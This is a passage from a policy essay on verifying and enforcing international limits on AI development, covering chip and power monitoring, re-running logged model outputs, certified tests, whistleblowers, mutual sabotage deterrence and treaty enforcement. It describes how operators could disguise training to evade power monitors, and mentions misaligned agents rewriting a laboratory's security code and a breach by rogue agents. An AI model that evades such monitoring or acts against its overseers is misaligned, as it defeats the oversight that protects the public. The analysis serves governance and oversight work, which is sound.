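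The AI chip itself could be used to check compliance. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which runs approved code in a sealed environment so that two parties can run a test without seeing each other's data. For new features, such as a tamper-proof meter that counts operations, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to come into wide use. Rivals would also struggle to trust these chips, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

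Separate devices placed near the chips, such as power sensors and recorders on network cables, avoid part of this problem. They are simple enough for two countries to inspect or build together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data center and the outside world, where one set of recorders could cover all traffic. Other devices could restrict traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. A model could still send text answers over the slow connections, but chips in different groups could not exchange the far larger amounts of data needed for efficient training.

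In their July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack and colleagues combine such devices with a *neutral data center* that rival countries would build and guard together. A laboratory would send its data there in encrypted form. The center would check the data against the laboratory's earlier commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The report has three main findings:

- Countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They could not verify rules on work inside data centers today, but they probably could after a few years of serious effort.
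- Detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would remain very hard to verify, partly because armed forces would resist inspection.
- Research and policy work started now would make later verification cheaper and reduce the security risks.

These findings are more convincing because Harack and colleagues make pessimistic technical assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms. But they also assume strong political will, and no country has built a neutral data center. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". It would handle both sides' most valuable models, making it an attractive target for thieves.

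### Checking a model that is already running

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 agents at once. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident would then need 24 servers, or 192 chips, which would draw about 0.2 MW and fit in two shipping containers. Even an inspector standing beside the servers might notice nothing unusual, because an agent rewriting a laboratory's security code uses chips in much the same way as a chatbot answering a customer.

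*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main compute thresholds do not cover the running of finished models. It also rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already have in production. The existing tools are mostly designed for operators who want them to work, and none of the methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

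One proposal is to classify a data center's work from its power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the operator used the best disguise tested, a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. All the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

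Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea by recording the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and then flagging anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 hidden periods of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. More seriously, the monitor can fail without warning if the original recordings are unreliable.

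Scher and Thiergart had expected such classification to be difficult against a determined state, so these results are encouraging. Both methods could help enforce a ban on training, but they classify running a model as permitted work, so they can't distinguish a laboratory's approved model from a misaligned one.

#### Re-running samples

Inspectors could learn more by repeating some of the work. The laboratory would log each job's inputs and outputs. Inspectors would choose jobs at random, run the declared model on the logged inputs using a computer they trust, and compare the outputs. If 1% of the log entries are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. In a large log, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries, not the size of the site. If each check repeats an hour of one chip's work, 300 checks take only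 12.5 chip-days. Sampling can't find work that is missing from the log, so inspectors would still need compute accounting.

Even an honest laboratory's results may not exactly match an inspector's rerun, because different chips round numbers differently. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a dishonest operator has some room to hide unauthorised work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can reproduce the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip exactly, even on different hardware, if the operator supplies the right details.

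*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares re-running with two alternatives. Sealed environments on chips are fast but require trust in the chip's maker. Cryptographic proofs can be checked by anyone without trusting the hardware, but they take a lot of extra computing, so they are not yet a practical way to check everything a large laboratory does.

Some of these tools have reached the pilot stage. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a re-running system for one rack of H200 chips. Amodo makes this kind of hardware, so it has a commercial interest in verification. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. A rack holds at most a few dozen chips, so these pilots are far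 from showing that the methods work across a whole laboratory.

#### Connecting the model to its tests

Even if re-running shows that a laboratory used the model it declared, inspectors would still need to know whether this was the model that passed the required tests. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in a sealed environment that records the exact code and weights used. Inspectors could then compare that record with the model in daily use.

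This would catch a laboratory that submitted a cautious version for testing and gave its staff a helpful-only version. It would also help with the timing gap that Kwon and Casper described, in which a company keeps training a model after assessing it. Further training changes the weights, so the model would no longer match the record, and the rules could require a new test.

Certification proves only that the results are genuine, and tests for misalignment are still poor. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper acknowledges that in 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It adds that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

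Certification also doesn't show what a model has permission to do. An approved model is much more dangerous if it can change the laboratory's training code than if it is confined to a sealed test. To check a model's permissions, inspectors would have to read the laboratory's access records and question its engineers. METR's team at Anthropic already has roughly this kind of access, but a laboratory would be far more reluctant to give it to inspectors from a rival country.

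### Checking people and ideas

Research into better training methods leaves even fewer traces than internal use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. At the rate used above, eight H100s would finish that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

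The paper, published in June, lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance, many of which focus on people, code and records. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

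For laboratories that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher prefers automated checks. Software could read research code and the work of AI agents, and send only suspected violations to a human. Many companies already scan their models' conversations for misuse, so they could fairly easily scan for banned research too. Proving to outsiders that the scan covers every copy of a model would be much harder.

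Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored clusters to look for new methods. This would help even if they had missed the original research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would want to test its ideas on a large cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all large clusters.

It helps that only tens of thousands of people, at a rough estimate, have the skills to advance frontier AI. Most would probably obey a law with serious penalties. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort by 90% to 99%, but calls this speculative.

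Automation would weaken the checks that depend on people. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 members would have a 99% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 20 members would have an 18% chance. If AI agents did most of the research, a government could run the project with a small team of loyal staff. This is one reason Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

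Checks on people also intrude on private life much more than counting chips does. Scher's list includes search warrants, monitoring software on work computers, and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is a good reason to start with them.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

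If efficiency triples each year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would need about 9,700 next year, 3,200 in two years and 1,100 in three. Within about a year, the site's power use would fall below 10 MW, the level at which satellites begin to miss data centers, and better chips would reduce it further.

Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to search more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, while the number that exceed 0.1 MW is somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000. They argue that searches for hidden chips would fail long before monitoring of known chips, because inspectors can keep watching a chip they have already found, however low the limit falls.

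Limits on research might slow the decline. If efficiency grew at a tenth of its usual exponential rate, it would take ten years to triple instead of one, and the satellites would stay useful much longer. A small hidden site might also benefit less from new methods than these figures suggest, because some of the most important improvements work differently at small and large scales. But nobody has tested how much a ban would slow research.

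Limits on training compute also miss improvements that come from how people use a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that a system trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it did much more computing for each answer.

### What is ready, and what researchers dispute

| Method | When could governments use it? | What does it cost in secrecy? | What can't it see? |
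|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, energy data and intelligence | Now | Little for the country being watched | Small sites, and usually what the chips are doing |
| Chip counts and cameras | As soon as countries allow access | Inspectors enter sensitive buildings | Undeclared sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Now, with some preparation | Depends on what staff reveal | Projects with a few loyal staff |
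| Location checks | After engineers protect the chips' keys better | Little, since they can show only a general location | What the chips are doing |
| Power and network monitors | Perhaps within months for simple devices, years for a full system | Patterns of use, and possibly data | Whether a running model is misaligned |
| Re-running samples | After larger pilots, and probably a neutral data center | High unless the trusted computer is secure | Work missing from the log |
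| Certified tests | Soon in simple form, later against a determined state | Low if the sealed environment holds | Dangers that the tests miss |
| New meters built into chips | Roughly 5 to 8 years, including wide use | Low in principle | Older chips without the meter |

Researchers disagree most about how soon the hardware will be trustworthy. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious work would be enough to verify rules for data centers. Baker and colleagues also think governments could eventually trust such checks, but they expect operators to be able to get around the hardware until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari worries more about timing, because the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. By the time those tools are ready, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to ensure that every chip included them.

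The five-year estimate looks reasonable for training, which needs a large site and follows a regular physical pattern, but optimistic for a hostile state's internal use of a model. Hardware might confirm which model was running, but inspectors would still need a good test for misalignment and an honest account of what the model was permitted to do.

It is also unclear how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. If progress depends on large experiments, controls on chips will slow research too, but if it depends more on good ideas, governments would need the more intrusive checks on people.

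Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In the invented race example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a 41% chance of catching a cheat in time was enough. Three independent methods, each with a 20% chance of catching the cheat, would together have a 49% chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state careful enough to hide a building from satellites would also choose staff who were unlikely to report it.

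Governments could begin without an agreement by registering large clusters of chips, paying teams to attack the prototypes, and keeping AI data centers away from military sites so that later inspections would reveal less about the military. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

A domestic regulator would be a sensible first user of these tools. It could require a laboratory to install the monitors and open its access records. Such a trial could show whether the tools work on internal models before two rival governments had to rely on them.

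## What could be done about a country that cheats or stays out?

Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments must decide how to respond, and their options depend on who cheated. A small state that trains a forbidden model on imported chips has few ways to retaliate against punishment. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and sell things the rest of the world needs, so most threats against them are hard to believe. Threats also can't influence a government that doesn't know what a model in one of its own laboratories is doing.

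### From a private word to a missile

A government with good evidence can raise it privately within hours. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the finding, and within about three weeks several governments had pressed South Africa into calling off the test. Even Cold War rivals could work together against a third country. But South Africa kept its nuclear programme and later built six bombs.

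If a private challenge fails, the accuser can go public, and the countries that supply chips can stop selling them to the accused country. They can also cut off its access to rented computing almost at once, but it keeps the chips it already owns.

Researchers disagree about how often broader sanctions work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition, because he thought force had decided many of the others. Sanctions are also slow. Iran signed a nuclear deal in 2015, about three years after the harshest measures against its oil and banks began. A laboratory could train several generations of models in that time.

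Large economies can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend some of their restrictions on each other.

| Response | Who could act, and how fast? | Against a small state | Against a nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Any government with evidence, within hours | Strong if the state's allies join in | Useful if the accused did not know, or wants a quiet way out |
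| Public accusation | Any government, within days, at the risk of exposing its sources | May frighten off investors and partners | Embarrassing but easy to deny |
| Loss of chips and trade | Chip-supplying countries, in hours for rented computing and weeks for deliveries | Severe, because it can't make its own | Slows China; hard to use against the United States |
| Sanctions | Large economies, in weeks, with effects over years | Painful, and sometimes enough | Invites retaliation |
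| Sabotage | A few intelligence services, usually after months of preparation | Feasible | Feasible, but the target can do the same |
| Military force | A few armed forces, within days | Credible unless a nuclear power protects the state | Barely credible, because of the risk of nuclear war |

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Two great powers could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without any treaty, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race will lead them to do so by default. They reason that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger them if it didn't. Its rivals lose either way, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait for the outcome.

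*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which no power makes a bid for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to disable the attempt. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. To keep the stand-off stable, the powers would tell each other which projects they fear, build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually allow inspections.

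*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, argues that AI projects are easy to attack because frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. A laboratory could protect itself better, but the time and effort would slow it down.

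MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side fired nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back. Under MAIM, however, a country attacks before its rival has done any harm. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this policy of striking first reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when he says peace lasted because neither side could gain by doing so.

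### Would a rival see it in time?

Hendrycks most wants to deter a kind of internal deployment he calls an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI agents do AI research without people. Satellites would probably miss the agents, since even 10,000 of them would need only about 1.6 MW at 50 agents to a server. The clusters that train the next model would be easier to find, but they look the same whether people or agents designed the training, so a rival would need a spy or access to the laboratory's logs to tell which.

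AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spying to monitor a project also looks the same as spying to copy it. A government that expects an attack based on a mistake has a reason to attack first.

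The two sides disagree about how much warning there would be. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers it plausible that automated research would move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months to years. Even the slower estimate leaves less time than it seems to, because a foreign intelligence service would probably be no quicker than OpenAI, which took about eight weeks to understand its own agents' behavior in 2026.

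### Where is the red line?

MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: the target can't get what it wants without crossing it, the threatening state can monitor it, and both understand where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, has the will to act, and can impose a loss greater than the target's gain, and that the target's government weighs costs and benefits.

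MIRI thinks the main flaw in MAIM is its red line, because a laboratory can hand research over to its models gradually, without any single step that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections that would make the line easier to monitor. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible unless a government can already detect violations.

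Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. A government that misjudges the line will learn of its mistake from the first small act of sabotage.

The comparison only partly works. Everyone notices a blackout, while the share of research done by models rises gradually in every leading laboratory, including the accuser's. The nuclear threat also counts against MAIM, because if it keeps China from attacking the American grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centers. Wildeford and Delaney make this second point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, citing the 2018 American nuclear policy review.

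### Does an attack end a programme, or only delay it?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet started running. Defenders of the strike note that Iraq never got plutonium from Osirak and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that the attack backfired because it led Saddam Hussein to replace an unfocused weapons effort with a determined, secret programme based on enriched uranium. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam already saw a bomb as useful against Israel in the late 1970s, which suggests that he might have pursued one even without the strike.

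The historians disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked, and archival evidence cannot settle that. But the programme continued for a decade after the strike and ended only after Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers.

Sabotage has a similar record. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. MIRI says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The journalist David Sanger reported that American officials estimated the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed such claims because inspectors' figures showed Iran's enrichment capacity growing during the same period.

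In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump said the attacks had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed it by months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained more than ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, though Iran would have to enrich it further for a standard weapon. Afterwards Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the attacks also made it harder to know what was left.

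Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emption against Iran. They want sabotage to hold off superintelligence for some years while governments build something more stable, and they don't claim it would end a project for good. They also argue that the threat of sabotage makes a rival spend money on defenses. A delay of a year or two could help a great deal if governments used it well.

But sabotage slows only the project it hits. If Chinese sabotage set the United States back by six months, China would take the lead, just as it would if the United States paused for that long. Unless China stopped too, it would become the one bidding for dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects that an attacker who kept racing would provoke escalation, while one who offered to stop as well would have a better chance of a settlement.

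A bombed data center might take longer to replace than a centrifuge hall, especially while AI memory chips are scarce. But a trained model is much harder to destroy than a data center, because its owner can keep copies of the weights in several places and run them on a few hundred chips. An attack during training may destroy only the work done since the last saved copy. Bombing a large cluster could therefore delay the next model by months and do almost nothing to stop internal use of the current one.

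MIRI concludes that MAIM can't rely on *deterrence by denial*, in which the target gives up because it expects to fail. If sabotage only causes delay, the attacker would have to use *deterrence by punishment*, threatening to harm other things the target values. The conflict would then extend beyond data centers and be closer to an ordinary war.

### Could the powers keep the fighting small?

Delaney ranks the ways China might attack American AI projects. Cyberattacks come first, followed by deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, and then assassinations of leading researchers. The later steps are conventional missiles, nuclear strikes on AI sites, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the country. The early steps give both governments time to negotiate but are also the least likely to stop a project.

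*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In a later essay, Mazarr summarises their main objection, which is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studied the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and could easily misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race itself. They argue that without agreed signals, frightened governments would attack with even less warning.

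Better security could make matters worse by making rival projects harder to sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists but insecure enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour, but this conflicts with protecting weights from theft.

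Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months at about 25%. He gets this by multiplying three guesses: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He treats the three as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

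Mazarr would replace the threats with a public promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks no single moment will justify a war. His plan relies on good intelligence gathering, continued investment, and resilience. Resilience includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure and protecting power grids and hospitals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting it.

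The great advantage of resilience is that a country can start alone, and protecting its hospitals frightens nobody. But if it hid its data centers, inspectors couldn't count the chips in them. A government that promised not to attack would also be unable to respond with force if a foreign laboratory were losing control of its model. Mazarr's plan is most suitable if he is right that progress will be gradual.

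Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan. In peacetime, the taboo against bombing another country's companies still strongly protects a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state.

### Enforcement under a treaty

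The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues also proposes a series of escalating responses, but members would agree on them beforehand. They would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and apply ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, they would disrupt the development of superintelligence directly. They would also offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, or suppress the AI projects of those that refused.

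The biggest improvement over MAIM is the earlier red line. A limit of 10^24 operations per training run is precise, whereas a government can argue for months about whether research has become "fully automated". MIRI recommends this kind of line, drawn around chip production or large clusters, in its critique of MAIM.

Agreed procedures could also reduce the risk of war. Suppose an intelligence agency finds an undeclared site with 1,000 chips, enough to reach the cap in roughly two to four weeks. The treaty could give the accused country two days to explain and five days to admit inspectors. Refusal would itself be a violation, and chip and trade penalties would start automatically on the sixth day. Members could consider disabling the site only after that, and they would have to announce the target, the reason and what would make them stop. The accused government could end the crisis at any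 stage, and it would have less reason to mistake an attack on one building for the start of a war.

This timetable suits training, but it is too slow for the use of a finished model.

A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could veto penalties, but the 2015 Iran deal was designed to prevent this. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could block that vote, so no country could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and sanctions are much weaker when two large economies ignore them.

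Force raises a legal problem too. The UN Charter allows it only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and the Council unanimously condemned the strike on Osirak. Members of an AI treaty could consent in advance to some measures against themselves, but they couldn't consent on behalf of a country that never joined.

MIRI and Hendrycks disagree partly about whether the threat of sabotage or inspections would come first. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments won't bother with inspections until they fear sabotage, though they agree that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. MIRI wants limits and inspections in place before dangerous models exist. The treaty looks safer if governments will sign it, but if they won't, some form of MAIM may develop whether or not anyone recommends it.

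### When the strongest member breaks the rules

The draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto on its council, so the council could not order penalties against either. If one violated the treaty, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. That is a serious threat between near-equals, but carrying it out would restart the race.

Great powers have occasionally corrected a violation without being attacked. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The United States complained for years and made the radar an obstacle to further arms agreements. The Soviet Union stopped work on it in 1987 and admitted the violation in 1989. The six-year delay was acceptable because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no advantage, but a laboratory would benefit from a forbidden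 model as soon as it started using it.

The Iran deal is a less encouraging example. The United States left it in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. European governments objected but could not make up for the lost trade, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

The countries that supply chips could in theory refuse to sell them to American laboratories, but a threat to do so would be believable only if several suppliers made it together, and perhaps not even then. South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defense, and chip factories everywhere use American tools.

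A treaty might restrain the United States more effectively if it were enforced through American law. If Congress made violations a crime, executives would risk prison, employees could report them, and a court could order the laboratory to stop. A president who wanted to cheat could still pardon the offenders or tell prosecutors not to charge them. China's courts are not independent enough to enforce a treaty this way, so an agreement that relied on domestic courts would restrain the United States more than China.

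### A model that its own government has not noticed

All these threats depend on someone in the target government deciding whether to cheat, but a misaligned model can cause harm without anyone making that decision. If the July breach had hit a Chinese company, nobody in Washington or at OpenAI could have explained it to Beijing for the first nine days. If Beijing had responded with sabotage during those days, it would have punished a government that had done nothing deliberately, and Washington might have seen the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

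The first need in such a crisis is to establish who, or what, is responsible. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. The suspected government might also need time to find out for itself, and a rival that has spent years threatening sabotage would struggle to get it to share logs.

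Threats can make an accident worse by giving a government a reason to hide it. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. By September governments had agreed on two conventions through the IAEA, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping the country affected.

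An AI agreement could exempt a government from penalties if it reported an accident within 24 hours, kept the model switched off and let foreign experts examine the records. Some governments would try to pass off a deliberate violation as an accident, so the exemption should not cover a second incident of the same kind at the same laboratory.
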